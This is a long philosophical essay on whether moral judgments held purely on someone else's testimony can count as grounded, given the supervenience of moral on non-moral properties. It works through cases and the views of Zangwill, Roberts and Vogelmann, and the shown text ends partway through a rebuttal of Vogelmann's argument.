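# Can moral judgments held on testimony count as grounded, given the supervenience requirement?

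## What is a moral judgment held on testimony, and why might it lack a ground?

Moral testimony is one person's assertion of a moral claim, which another person takes as a reason to believe it. Since about 2000, philosophers have written extensively about whether adults should form moral beliefs in this way. Few of them object to relying on other people's word about train times or the weather, but they disagree about whether it is also acceptable to do so for claims like "that was wrong" or "you may do that".

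Part of the dispute concerns supervenience, the thesis that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral respect, such as who was hurt or what the agent intended. If an act's wrongness always depends on such features, then a person who judges it wrong should presumably be responding to some of them. Someone who relies entirely on an adviser does not seem to respond to any of them, so it is unclear whether the judgment has a ground.

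### Peter and John

Peter plans to go hiking tomorrow and cannot work out whether it will rain. He checks the weather forecast, sees that it is for sun, and believes it. If a friend asks why he expects sun, he cites the forecast and says he trusts it.

John wonders whether it is permissible to spend money on the cinema when he could use it to buy food for a homeless man. After much thought he still can't decide, so he asks his friend Sofia. He has good reason to trust her, because whenever they disagreed about a moral question, he later admitted that she was right. Sofia tells him that it is permissible, and John believes her. If anyone asks him why it is permissible, he can answer only that Sofia said so and that he trusts her.

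The two men have the same kind of reason for what they believe: a reliable source holds that it is true. Yet many readers think something is missing only in John's case. They expect him to have something to add about the money, the man or the film, but they don't expect Peter to add anything about air pressure.

Other pairs of cases produce the same reaction. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, imagines a holidaymaker on the way to a boxing match whose friend tells her first that the stadium is on 21st Street, and then that it is wrong to watch boxing. It would be ordinary to take the friend's word on the address, but strange to turn back to the hotel because of the second remark. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, points out that a diner may let a companion calculate the tip just because it is convenient, but may not hand over a moral question for that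 reason. Her example rules out one easy explanation of the reaction, that people dislike it when someone hands over any reasoning they could do alone.

Non-philosophers share this reaction. Andow (2020), in *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, tested ordinary intuitions and confirmed that people treat moral and descriptive testimony differently. The cause is harder to settle. Andow examined whether the difference comes from beliefs about the nature of the two subjects or about how much deception and disagreement each contains. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, trace the suspicion of moral deference to a more general suspicion of deferring to an epistemic peer, roughly someone no better placed to judge than oneself. Their explanation fits many real exchanges but fits John's case poorly, since his past disagreements with Sofia suggest that she is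 the better judge. Paulina Sliwa, whose view Fileva discusses, attributes the suspicion to the agent's ignorance in cases where someone needs to be told what should be obvious, such as that burning cats for fun is wrong. The answer to John's question is not obvious in this way, and Fileva replies that deference troubles people over hard questions too.

People who share the intuition therefore disagree about its source, and some of their explanations would leave John's belief well grounded. Fletcher claims only that pure moral deference "seems" problematic, because it may seem so without being so. The intuition alone is not enough to show that John's belief lacks a ground.

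### Three ways of relying on someone else

A woman who has never seen a modern farm reads that animals suffer on them, trusts the report and concludes that eating meat is wrong. She has taken a non-moral fact on trust and drawn the moral conclusion herself. Someone considering the death penalty can likewise rely on others for how much pain an execution causes, whether it deters crime, and what share of prisoners the courts later exonerate. When someone accepts a moral claim only because the speaker has much more non-moral information, philosophers call the deference impure, and hardly anyone objects to it.

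Suppose instead that the woman already knows about the suffering, and a friend persuades her that it counts against eating meat. The friend started her thinking, but her belief now rests on the suffering and on her grasp of why it matters. One sign of this, Fileva notes, is that the friend could later change his mind without that being enough to change hers.

John has done neither of these things. He already has the facts, and Sofia gives him no argument. He lacks the moral verdict and takes it from her. This is pure moral deference, in which a person fills a gap in their moral thinking by taking someone else's word. In a definition that Fletcher quotes, Sarah McGrath says the person who defers treats the adviser as having "purely moral information that one lacks".

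Clear examples of moral judgments held purely on testimony are hard to construct, because a hearer can often infer non-moral facts from a purely moral claim. Fletcher imagines two people who both believe that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain, one of whom is an expert on which animals feel pain. When the expert says that eating fish is wrong, the other can infer that fish feel pain and then reach the moral conclusion independently. Fletcher finds the same flaw in an example from Philip Nickel, in which a man's friend, who is addicted to heroin and alcohol, asks him for rent money. The man asks his mother, who tells him to promise to lend the money once the friend has got his life together. Nickel meant the case to be troubling, but Fletcher replies that the son can easily treat his mother's verdict as evidence of what she expects to happen if he lends the money now.

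Two of Fletcher's cases avoid the problem. In one, a colleague remarks that her cousin did something immoral but is interrupted before she can explain, and the hearer, with no idea what the cousin did, concludes that he acted wrongly. In the other, which Fletcher takes from McGrath, someone knows every relevant fact about the death penalty that the adviser knows, leans towards thinking it permissible or is undecided, and then judges it impermissible solely because the adviser does. John's case resembles this one, provided that Sofia knows nothing about the homeless man or John's finances that John doesn't. Otherwise, he could be using her answer as evidence that the man has already eaten.

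Moral outsourcing is narrower still. A person outsources a moral judgment when his only ground for it is that a reliable judge holds it. The definition concerns his reason for the belief, which may differ from how he acquired it. Someone brought up to believe that killing innocent people is wrong may have learned this entirely from parents and teachers, and may be unable to give any reason for it. She has relied on testimony, but she takes the wrongness to be plain and does not offer her parents' opinion as her reason. John's only reason for his judgment is Sofia's opinion.

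A hearer can still be outsourcing a judgment when the adviser gives reasons. Sofia might tell John that he may go because he already gives a fair share of his income to charity. If John sees how that supports her verdict, he has begun to be persuaded, but if he can only repeat it without understanding why it should matter, he still accepts the verdict on her authority.

### Supervenience, in acts and in judges

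A critic who wants to show that outsourcing leaves a belief without a ground, and does not merely make it sound odd, can appeal to supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces the idea with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second act could not be right if it were exactly like this one in every other way, including how much the manager stole and how, the trust that customers had placed in the bank, what became of the money, and every consequence. If another manager's act was right, something else about it must differ. For example, the client may have agreed to the transfer.

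Philosophers usually trace the discussion of supervenience in ethics to R. M. Hare in 1952. Franzén's *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience* quotes at length Hare's example of two pictures, one a replica of the other. A visitor can sensibly say that the pictures are alike except that one is signed, but not that they are alike except that one is good. Her listeners would ask what makes the difference, and if she replied that nothing does, they would suspect her of misusing the word "good". Hare allowed that people sometimes cannot specify what makes one picture good and another not, but he insisted that something always does. His concession matters for John because it means that failing to name the relevant feature does not by itself violate supervenience.

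In current philosophical usage, supervenience is only a pattern of covariation: moral properties never vary unless non-moral properties do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, a supervenience thesis does not explain this pattern. To say that the theft makes the manager's act wrong is to go further and make a claim about grounding. Nor is supervenience peculiar to morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005), in its general entry on the subject, notes that philosophers have also claimed that mental and aesthetic properties supervene on physical ones. Tomorrow's sunshine presumably cannot vary without some variation in the physical state of the atmosphere, about which Peter knows next to nothing. So supervenience alone cannot be what separates John from Peter.

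In 1988, James Klagge distinguished ontological supervenience, which relates moral properties to other properties, from ascriptive supervenience, which relates a person's moral judgments to that person's beliefs about the cases. According to the ascriptive thesis, anyone who believes that two cases are alike in every non-moral respect but judges them morally different makes a mistake. Suppose an auditor condemns one embezzlement and excuses another while believing that they match in every detail. She makes this mistake even if the two embezzlements in fact differ in some way she has missed. An auditor who wrongly believes that two matching embezzlements differ can judge them differently without making this mistake, although at least one of her judgments must be false.

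The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four possible explanations of the mistake. The auditor may have made at least one false judgment, or at least one unjustified judgment. She may have judged in a way that conflicts with the meaning of moral words, as Hare's gallery visitor does, or her fault may itself be ethical, such as unfairness. The most prominent approach is the one that appeals to the meaning of moral words. If it is right, no one can make moral judgments at all without some respect for supervenience. Philosophers who doubt that there are any moral properties can also accept the ascriptive thesis, since it describes only how people may combine their judgments.

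### The puzzle and two conclusions

With both theses in hand, the case against John takes four steps:

1. Whether an act is right or wrong rests on its non-moral features.
2. A person who judges the act must respect that dependence.
3. John's only reason is that Sofia, a reliable judge, thinks he may go to the cinema, which is a fact about Sofia and not about going to the cinema.
4. John's verdict therefore seems to rest on nothing relevant to whether he may go.

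This reasoning has a gap, because Peter's reason is also a fact about his source, namely that forecasters expect sun. The ground of his belief is different from the ground of the fact, which is whatever makes the day sunny. Nobody objects to this difference, because a good forecast is evidence about the sky. If Sofia is as reliable as John thinks, her opinion would seem to be evidence about what is permissible in the same way. The demand that a judge respect supervenience can therefore set John apart from Peter only if it restricts what can ground a moral belief, since no similar demand restricts what can ground a belief about the weather.

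The strong conclusion is that Sofia's opinion gives John no ground for his belief. However good her record, if he has nothing else to offer, his conviction is groundless, and he should presumably go back to being undecided. The weak conclusion is that her opinion does ground his belief, and he may even know that he is permitted to go, but a belief held on testimony is second-rate. Nickel and Alison Hills, both of whom Fletcher quotes, defend weak conclusions. They hold that people morally ought to understand why their moral beliefs are true, and that without this understanding even a right action lacks the worth it would otherwise have.

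Robert Hopkins similarly distinguishes critics who think moral testimony cannot make knowledge available from critics who think it can, but that people should not use it. The first position is close to the strong conclusion but not identical to it. The woman who learned from her parents that killing innocent people is wrong may know that it is, if such an upbringing reliably produces true beliefs. A defender of the strong conclusion can grant her that knowledge and deny only that "my parents think so" could be her reason.

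Fileva finds the moral complaint about deference more plausible than the epistemic one. She argues that a person needs only an adviser he can justifiably regard as more reliable than himself to gain justification from that adviser's word, and that most people know somebody wiser than they are about some moral matters. Her argument answers critics who think that good advisers don't exist or can't be identified. It does not yet answer a critic who accepts that Sofia is reliable but denies that her reliability can ground John's belief. That critic has to rely on the second step of the puzzle, and the strength of that step depends heavily on what respect for supervenience requires. It could require giving matching verdicts to matching cases, accepting that some feature of the act makes the verdict true, or knowing what that feature is and seeing how it supports the verdict.

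## What does the supervenience requirement ask of a person who judges?

John can respect supervenience in three increasingly demanding ways. The consistency demand requires only that he give the same verdict on any two cases he believes to be alike in their non-moral features. The existence demand adds that he must accept that some non-moral feature of the cinema trip makes it permissible. The grasp demand adds that he must know which feature that is and understand how it supports the verdict. With only Sofia's verdict to go on, John can meet the consistency and existence demands but not the grasp demand. The case against him therefore depends on whether supervenience gives any reason to impose the grasp demand.

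### Matching verdicts for matching cases

Let N(x) be the set of non-moral features of a case x, and let V(x) be the verdict on it. The consistency demand is then:

If N(x) = N(y), then V(x) = V(y).

This means that V(x) = f(N(x)) for some function f, so the verdict on a case x depends only on N(x). Because the requirement applies to a person's judgments and not to the moral facts, N(x) here contains the features the person believes the case to have.

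The supervenience requirement restricts f very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that supervenience is compatible even with the idea that everyone ought always to do what one particular person wants. A tyrant who judged by that rule could be consistent.

The demand needs one restriction on N, which must leave out people's moral opinions about the case, at least when those opinions serve only as evidence. If N(x) could include the fact that Sofia approves of x, then any two cases on which she gave different answers would count as different, and John could never be inconsistent by following her.

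John's verdict meets the requirement even with this restriction, because the requirement concerns consistency between verdicts and he has given only one. He could violate it only by giving another verdict that conflicted with this one. If he is also ready to call any exactly matching trip permissible, he is as consistent as anyone could require, and he can be ready to do so without knowing anything about f.

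When someone breaks the supervenience requirement, the four possible mistakes listed in the Stanford entry (a false judgment, an unjustified one, a conceptual confusion, an ethical fault) bear differently on whether the person's judgments are grounded. Suppose an auditor condemns one embezzlement and excuses another that she believes to be identical. If her mistake is a false judgment, then her two verdicts and her belief that the cases match can't all be true, but this doesn't show which of them is poorly grounded. Conceptual confusion and unfairness don't directly concern grounds. Only the charge of an unjustified judgment does, and it applies to at least one of two clashing judgments, not to a single verdict like John's.

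The demand also covers different cases depending on whether supervenience is weak or strong. Philosophers distinguish the two using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Under weak supervenience, two things in the same possible world cannot differ morally if they are alike in every non-moral respect. Strong supervenience extends the ban to things in different worlds. Weak supervenience would therefore allow the right acts to be those that maximise happiness in one world and those that satisfy Kant's categorical imperative in another, but strong supervenience would not.

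In *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, Väyrynen (2016) uses an example from Hare to explain the appeal of the strong version. If St Francis was good, then anyone exactly like him in every other respect would have to be good too, and it seems to make no difference whether that person exists or is merely possible.

A supervenience requirement on people who make moral judgments should cover every case they consider, real or imagined. Exact duplicates hardly ever occur in real life, so a requirement limited to actual cases would almost never apply. But people also judge imagined cases. Suppose John says that he may go to the cinema, but that it would have been wrong for someone exactly like him in exactly the same situation to go. His listeners would be as puzzled as if he had said this about two real trips.

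The supervenience requirement does not commit a person who judges to strong supervenience as a thesis about moral properties. That thesis is disputed. Hattiangadi (2018), in *Moral supervenience*, argues against it assuming non-naturalism, the view that moral properties are fundamentally different in kind from natural ones. Roberts (2018), in *Why Believe in Normative Supervenience?*, counts only a few other dissenters in metaethics. One of them, Alison Hills, is also a prominent critic of moral deference, so her criticism of deference presumably doesn't rely on supervenience.

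Accepting strong supervenience would not require John to know which features matter, either. The Stanford entry discusses one version on which it is a conceptual truth that anything with a moral property has some base property that guarantees that moral property, though people may not know which one. John can readily agree that the cinema trip has such a base property.

### Accepting that something makes the verdict true

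Consistency is only a matter of covariation, and two things can vary together without either making the other so. Zangwill, in *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties* (2017), gives the example of the set of all good things. Belonging to this set is necessary and sufficient for being good, but it doesn't make anything good. Similarly, many philosophers have held that God would necessarily approve of whatever is good, although his approval doesn't make it good. If Sofia never made a moral mistake, her opinions would match what is permissible in the same way, but her opinion still wouldn't make the cinema trip permissible. John treats her opinion as a sign that the trip is permissible, not as what makes it so.

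Zangwill therefore proposes a principle about dependence, the Because Constraint. The first half, about moral facts, is that if something has a moral property, it has that property because of some natural property. Caligula's act, for instance, may have been bad because he took pleasure in causing pain for its own sake. Zangwill uses "natural" to mean people's mental states and any physical or social facts that also help to make things right or wrong. The second half, about judges, is that people who judge that something has a moral property should think it has that property because of some natural property or other.

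Zangwill also words this second half differently. He writes that the constraint "demands that we have in mind some natural basis for moral judgements". The two wordings sound alike, but they can come apart:

- John thinks that there is some feature N such that the trip is permissible because of N.
- There is some feature N such that John thinks the trip is permissible because of N.

A detective who finds an empty safe can believe that somebody took the money without suspecting anyone in particular. Similarly, John believes that something about the trip makes it permissible. This belief satisfies the existence demand and Zangwill's wording about thinking that there is a natural property. But John can't say what makes the trip permissible, so he doesn't seem to satisfy the wording about having a basis in mind.

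He might reply that he does have a basis in mind, since he knows all the facts and the trip must be permissible because of all of them together. Zangwill's account leaves little room for this reply, because Zangwill holds that a moral fact depends on only one natural basis, although many different natural properties are sufficient for it. All the facts about John's evening might together be sufficient for the trip to be permissible, but they include the colour of the cinema seats, which presumably has nothing to do with why he may go.

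Sofia could help John by adding her reason. If he takes her word that he may go because he already gives a fair share of his income to charity, he has a particular natural basis in mind, even if he can't see why it should matter. Zangwill does not require him to see this. Zangwill writes that someone can judge that cutting up one person to save five is wrong because it is an act of that kind, and have nothing further to say about why. So even the stricter wording of the Because Constraint requires less than the grasp demand, and a person can satisfy it entirely on testimony, as long as the adviser names the feature.

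### Is it irresponsible to judge without knowing the feature?

Zangwill made a stronger claim in his earlier *Moral Epistemology and the Because Constraint* (2006). A person can recognise a clock or a snail without knowing what it is made of, and investigate its composition afterwards. Zangwill argues that moral properties are different, because people can know them only by knowing a thing's natural properties and how the two are connected. He compares morality to a London double-decker bus, whose passengers must enter on the lower deck to reach the upper one. He concludes that judging a thing morally while ignorant of its natural properties is "irresponsible", and even worse than letting an irrelevant feature such as red hair affect the judgment.

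This charge fits someone who hears that a colleague's cousin did something immoral and believes it without any idea what the cousin did. It doesn't obviously fit John, who knows about the money, the man and the film but not how these facts bear on what he may do. Zangwill also makes an exception for "authority and inductive cases" when he observes that people in fact make moral judgments only on the basis of natural beliefs. He doesn't repeat the exception when he later calls ignorant judgment irresponsible, so it is unclear whether he would excuse someone who relies on an authority.

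There is a good reason to excuse people who judge on testimony. Suppose that Sofia reaches a moral judgment by considering the natural facts and working out what they support. When she tells John her conclusion, his access to the moral property still depends on natural properties, although she did the reasoning. Zangwill's argument shows at most that somebody must reason from the natural facts to the moral judgment.

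Zangwill also concludes that knowledge of the connections between natural and moral properties is a priori, meaning that it does not come from observation. If he is right, Sofia is more like a mathematician than like Peter's forecasters, whose instruments respond to the atmosphere. But people also accept theorems from mathematicians whose proofs they couldn't follow, so this difference alone does not make her testimony worthless.

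The Because Constraint also applies beyond morality, as Zangwill stresses. If a car is parked illegally, something about where and when it is parked makes it illegal. If a dish is not kosher, something about the dish, such as containing pork, makes it so. Yet a driver can reasonably believe a traffic warden who tells him his car is parked illegally, even if he doesn't know which rule he has broken, and a guest can rely on a rabbi's word about the dish. Both assume there is an explanation and leave the details to someone who knows. If the Because Constraint made John's belief groundless, it should make theirs groundless too.

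The Stanford entry raises a related worry about Zangwill's claim that moral knowledge is a priori. Chess and law seem to share the "because" structure, but people learn the rules of both from experience. So the structure alone doesn't seem to settle how someone comes to know that a move is winning, or that an act is illegal or wrong.

### The ground of the fact and the ground of the belief

Zangwill warns that the words "ground" and "reason" can refer either to what makes a moral claim true or to what justifies someone in believing it, a distinction that bears directly on the puzzle about John. The Because Constraint is about what makes the claim true. On Zangwill's view, a person who makes a moral judgment is committed to there being natural facts on which the moral fact depends, but those facts need not be their evidence.

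In John's case, the ground of the fact might be that he already gives a fair share to charity. The ground of his belief is Sofia's opinion and her good record. Justification has its own kind of dependence, and Zangwill applies the Because Constraint to judgments of rationality as well as to moral ones. If John's belief is justified and a neighbour's identical belief is not, something must explain the difference. Even if the two cinema trips are alike in every respect, the explanation may be that the neighbour asked an adviser with a terrible record.

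The last step of the puzzle conflates the ground of a moral belief with the ground of the moral fact. Sofia's opinion doesn't make the trip permissible. But to conclude from this that her opinion cannot justify John's belief, a critic must also assume that the ground of a moral belief must be, or at least include, the ground of the moral fact. Neither supervenience nor the existence demand implies this.

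### Roberts's objection

In *Depending on the Thick*, Debbie Roberts (2017) challenges the idea that moral judgments must rest on natural or other non-normative features. She distinguishes four versions of this idea, which concern different things: how people in fact form moral judgments, what a judgment must be like to count as moral, how people must justify one, and what moral properties themselves depend on. She argues that none of the four is a conceptual truth or a truism.

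Roberts objects to the version about how people form judgments by observing that they often reach the overall verdict first. Someone can sense that something is morally dubious about an action and look for the reason only later, if at all. Her argument about justification relies on thick concepts, such as "cruel" and "generous", which seem both to describe and to evaluate. Someone who is asked why an act was wrong might answer that it was cruel, and that it was cruel because it gratuitously harmed an innocent person. But "gratuitous" means that the harm was unjustified, and "innocent" means that the victim had done nothing wrong. Each answer brings in more evaluation, and Roberts sees nothing in people's moral concepts that guarantees the chain of answers ever ends in purely non-normative features.

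Zangwill replies that some moral facts do depend on others, as when someone ought to apologise because of an earlier wrong, but that these chains of dependence must end in natural facts. He also doubts that the usual thick concepts are evaluative. In his view, "kind" and "rude" are psychological descriptions, and a person can be too kind to be a lion tamer or not rude enough to be a political journalist. He accepts that calling someone a snake or a pig does combine description and evaluation.

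He rejects all four of Roberts's options for the status of the constraint and instead combines two of them. He holds that making a moral judgment partly consists in being subject to a norm of basing it on something natural, and that people can break this norm, just as a thief can steal while knowing that he ought not to. He suspects that Roberts's option about justification treats the natural facts as evidence for the judgment, which he himself never claimed.

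The examples of kindness and rudeness do not fully answer Roberts, since she needs only the possibility that some evaluative terms can't be translated into natural ones. But John can remain neutral in this dispute. Roberts agrees that moral judgments must have some ground, and she imagines someone who calls a film good while insisting that he has no reasons for the claim, or that nothing about the film makes it good. She takes this as evidence that he hasn't mastered the concept "good". John would say neither. His reason is Sofia's opinion, and he thinks that something about the trip makes it permissible. But Roberts's position doesn't help him meet the grasp demand, because he can't point to a thick feature of the trip or a natural one.

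### When a feature counts in one case but not in another

So far "alike" has meant alike in every non-moral respect. In everyday argument, people compare cases that are only roughly similar, so it helps to know which feature is morally relevant. If John knew that going to the cinema is permissible because he already gives a fair share to charity, he could conclude that going to a concert next week is probably permissible too.

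The conclusion is only probable, because the feature that makes an act permissible in one case may fail to do so in another. Suppose John has promised to spend next week's money on a meal for the homeless man. He still gives a fair share to charity, but the promise defeats the permission. Zangwill calls such features defeaters and holds that there is no definite limit to how many could arise. In his account, the fair share alone makes the cinema trip permissible, and the absence of a promise is just a condition that has to hold. The fair share guarantees that the trip is permissible only when combined with the absence of every possible defeater. Someone who argues from one case to another therefore assumes that no defeater is present, which is hard to be certain of.

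Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, goes further. Particularists deny that general principles can capture what people ought to do. Roberts attributes to Dancy a view she calls radical holism, or something similar. On this view, a feature that makes one act wrong may not make another wrong, and may even contribute to a quite different moral property. For example, the pleasure an act brings normally counts in its favour, but Caligula's pleasure made his act worse.

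Particularism is compatible with the formal consistency demand, which applies only when N(x) and N(y) match completely. A particularist can accept that exact duplicates deserve the same verdict and still deny that any usable rule connects them to other cases. The Stanford entry points out that the function from non-moral features to verdicts could be very complicated, possibly just an infinite list of complete descriptions of worlds, each with a verdict. Nobody could learn or apply such a list. Zangwill thinks that extreme forms of particularism go too far, since people successfully argue from one case to another, but he agrees that a single "because" does not establish an exceptionless rule.

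John's bare verdict helps him little with new cases. He can safely apply it to an exact duplicate of tonight's trip, which he'll never encounter, but he can't tell whether the differences between the film and the concert matter. Someone who understands why the trip is permissible can make a reasonable guess about the concert and knows to check for things like promises. If Dancy is right, that person also has to look at each new case afresh, so the advantage is smaller than it would be under a simple rule. This advantage in handling other cases gives John a reason to want more than Sofia's answer, but it doesn't show that he lacks a ground for believing that he may go tonight. To show that, a critic of moral outsourcing such as the philosopher Vogelmann needs a constraint stronger than consistency or the mere existence of a relevant feature.

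## Does supervenience rule out moral outsourcing?

Vogelmann (2017), in *A Problem for Moral Naturalism*, tries to supply that stronger constraint. He combines supervenience with a common account of what a person needs to make moral judgments at all, and concludes that Sofia's opinion gives John no ground for his belief.

Other critics start from the reaction to cases like John's. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a puzzle that Sarah McGrath raised in 2011 for moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts for people to discover. Their view appears to conflict with intuitions about when it is appropriate to defer to an expert, such as the intuition that John's case differs from Peter's.

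Vogelmann thinks appeals to intuition end in stalemate, because opponents can explain the intuition away. Karen Jones argued in 1999 that people have good reason to distrust moral testifiers by default, and Julia Driver argued in 2006 that reliable moral testifiers are harder to identify than reliable sources on other matters. Vogelmann therefore tries to derive the ban on outsourcing from what his opponents already believe.

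### What a competent judge needs

Those opponents are moral naturalists, who hold that moral judgments describe ordinary natural facts. Suppose wrongness were just the property of lowering general well-being. Most people who call acts wrong have never heard of this theory, and many would reject it. If their judgments are nevertheless mostly right, naturalists have to explain how people pick out a property they can't describe.

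The usual explanation is that upbringing gives people mechanisms that respond to the property. These might include a sense of how closely an act resembles standard examples of cruelty or courage, a tendency to make certain judgments on sight, and habits of moral reasoning. Vogelmann attributes this view to naturalists who disagree about much else. For Richard Boyd, a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. David Copp holds that moral education instils dispositions and rules such as "torture is wrong". He thinks the resulting beliefs can be knowledge if the process is reliable, even when the believer has no idea which natural facts make them true. Frank Jackson starts from "folk morality", the network of shared opinions, principles and intuitions people must master to join moral debate. All three treat a competent judge as someone with suitable belief-forming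 dispositions.

Vogelmann derives what he calls the Doxastic Relevance Constraint from this picture ("doxastic" means concerning belief). Under this constraint, a naturalist may treat a way of responding or reasoning as a condition of moral competence only if it helps determine a person's moral convictions. Someone who never cries at cruelty can still be a competent judge, because crying doesn't affect what she believes. But a naturalist could perhaps require a disposition to condemn cruelty, since that helps determine her moral convictions.

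### Two thefts

Vogelmann connects competence with supervenience through an example. A fairly rich official steals from the funds of the government agency he works for, which supports families in a very poor region. Another official, equally rich and in a similar post at a similar agency, does the same. Sarah knows all this and judges one theft more reprehensible than the other. When people point out that there is no morally significant difference between the cases, she doesn't change her mind. When they ask what the difference is, she says there is none, except that one theft is more reprehensible.

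Bias could explain Sarah's answer, so Vogelmann adds that she knows neither man and has heard nothing that might sway her without her noticing. He concludes that she either doesn't realise what she is saying or is not competent to make moral judgments. He therefore treats acknowledging supervenience as a condition of competence, which he calls the Supervenience Constraint. Under this constraint, people must ground each moral judgment on non-moral considerations about the thing they are judging, and if the same considerations are available in another case, they ground an equivalent judgment there, other things being equal.

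The ceteris paribus clause allows for context. A large donation may be a sign of charity in one case but not in another, where the donor mainly wants a building named after him. When a judge believes that two situations are exactly alike, the clause makes no difference. In that case, Vogelmann writes, the two judgments must be equivalent and rest on equivalent reasons. The demand for equivalent reasons goes beyond the consistency demand, which concerns only verdicts.

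Naturalists can easily explain why competent judges comply with the supervenience requirement. Dispositions can't track a property unless they are regular, and regular dispositions produce like judgments in like cases. Judges don't have to formulate the requirement or try to obey it. If a judge fails to notice that two cases share the relevant features and gives them different verdicts, Vogelmann counts this as a failure of perception, not a violation, provided the judge is willing to revise her judgment when someone points out the match.

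### David, Joseph and Eleanor

Someone David trusts tells him that Joseph is charitable because Joseph is always willing to help people in need, even at his own expense, out of genuine concern for them. Call this explanation r. David accepts both the verdict and r, but he can't see how r supports the verdict. If he could, the speaker would have persuaded him, and he wouldn't be outsourcing his judgment. He is like someone who can repeat that water expands on freezing because its molecules form crystals, but who doesn't understand why forming crystals makes water expand. David cites the speaker when asked why he believes that Joseph is charitable, but he cites r when asked why Joseph is charitable.

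David then meets Eleanor, who as far as he can see matches Joseph in every relevant way. She is just as willing to help, for the same motives and at as great a cost in time and resources. She treats the people she helps with respect, and she isn't seeking social prestige. Because David is competent, he must accept that if his conviction about Joseph has a ground, the same conviction about Eleanor has one too. He can't rely on the speaker, who said nothing about Eleanor, and Vogelmann thinks that he can't rely on r either, since he doesn't see how it supports the verdict. But he can reason from one person to the other:

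- (i) Joseph is charitable.
- (ii) Joseph's character and Eleanor's do not differ in any morally significant way.
- (iii) Therefore, Eleanor is charitable.

Vogelmann accepts this inference. It gives David a new moral belief, and a habit of reasoning like this helps to keep a person's judgments coherent, so a naturalist may require it of every competent judge. He argues, however, that it is not enough, because the Supervenience Constraint also applies to reasons. Since David believes that Joseph is charitable because of r, he must acknowledge that Eleanor is charitable because of r too. He can't simply see that this is so, and needs a second inference:

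- (i') Joseph is charitable because of r.
- (ii') Eleanor is charitable as well.
- (iii') r is true of Eleanor too, and she and Joseph do not differ in any morally significant way.
- (iv') Therefore, Eleanor is charitable because of r.

Vogelmann doesn't deny that a competent person could draw this conclusion, but he considers the inference useless. It gives David no new verdict, since (ii') already states that Eleanor is charitable. He also doesn't learn from it that r can explain why someone is charitable, since (i') assumes this, and he still doesn't understand how r explains this. Reasoning about reasons is often useful, for instance when someone works out why an act is wrong and then applies the answer to a controversial case, but Vogelmann thinks David's second inference has no such use. He concludes that a naturalist can't require it and that someone who never thinks of it can still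 be a perfectly competent judge.

The full argument runs as follows:

1. A competent moral judge is someone whose moral beliefs come from suitable dispositions and habits of reasoning.
2. So a disposition that plays no part in determining moral beliefs cannot be a condition of competence.
3. Compliance with the Supervenience Constraint is a condition of competence.
4. Suppose that a reliable person's opinion can be the only ground of a moral conviction. Then David can have well-grounded convictions that Joseph is charitable, and that this is because of r, without seeing how r supports the verdict.
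5. To comply with the Supervenience Constraint when he meets Eleanor, David must acknowledge both that she is charitable and that she is charitable because of r.
6. He can acknowledge that she is charitable because of r only by drawing the inference (i')–(iv').
7. That inference plays no part in determining his moral beliefs.
8. So, by 2, a competent judge could lack any disposition to draw it, and in David's position would violate the Supervenience Constraint.
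9. This contradicts 3, so the supposition in 4 is false.

David himself may draw the second inference and comply. The contradiction comes from the possibility of an equally competent judge who doesn't.

### What the ban allows

Vogelmann concedes that people may rely on others for non-moral information, and that testimony can give people moral knowledge if it is a reliable way of forming moral beliefs.

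This second concession weakens the conclusion about John. If Sofia is as reliable as he thinks, he may know from her answer that going to the cinema is permissible, even though his conviction is groundless in Vogelmann's sense. If years later he still held the belief but had forgotten its source, he could count as knowing it in the same way that people know what they learned as children. It would be strange if remembering Sofia and her excellent record put him in a worse position than forgetting her. Vogelmann can reply that he is asking only which reasons a person may offer for a conviction, not which convictions amount to knowledge. But then a groundless conviction may be much less defective than it sounds.

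Vogelmann also remarks that people treat disagreement with a moral sage as a sign that they are probably mistaken. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore a view that could accommodate both this remark and the ban. On this view, nobody can reasonably form a moral judgment on someone else's word, but another person's word can be evidence that one has responded badly to the evidence one already had. If a diner calculates her share of the bill as £17.88, and the nine other people at the table all get £17.99, she should be less confident of her answer. In the same way, someone who thinks that eating meat is wrong could become less sure, or undecided, because a sage disagrees. That wouldn't help John, because he had not reached a verdict for Sofia to correct.

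Published replies to Vogelmann's paper are hard to find. None of the objections below comes from one, although several use points that other philosophers made in different debates.

### Advisers who give reasons

David's informant explains her verdict, but Sofia doesn't explain hers, so John has no belief about why his trip is permissible and no such belief to apply to a matching trip. He can reason as in (i)–(iii), and add that whatever makes his own trip permissible also makes the other one permissible. The conflict in David's case therefore doesn't arise for John. To extend the argument to John, Vogelmann relies on the further claim that someone's opinion can't ground a moral verdict if it can't also ground a belief about why the verdict is correct.

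Opponents can use Tobias Steinig's view to reject this claim. Jones and Schroeter (2014) report in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* that, for Steinig, speakers who add reasons to a claim stop giving testimony and start arguing or instructing. If he is right, people can receive moral verdicts by testimony but not the reasons for them, and premise 4 fails.

Jones and Schroeter reply that a claim that one thing is a reason for another is a proposition like any other. If people can learn by testimony which treatment is best for a particular cancer, they can also learn that solidarity with fellow union members is a reason to strike now. What matters is whether the hearer's justification still depends on the speaker's authority, as David's does. This reply seems right, and it supports premise 4. But Jones and Schroeter draw the opposite conclusion from such cases,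 because they think people can know moral reasons through testimony and even act for those reasons.

### Is the reason really idle?

Premise (ii') is unnecessary. If Joseph is charitable because of r, r is also true of Eleanor, and they don't differ in any morally significant way, then Eleanor is charitable because of r, and therefore she is charitable. So David could start with the reason and derive the verdict from it.

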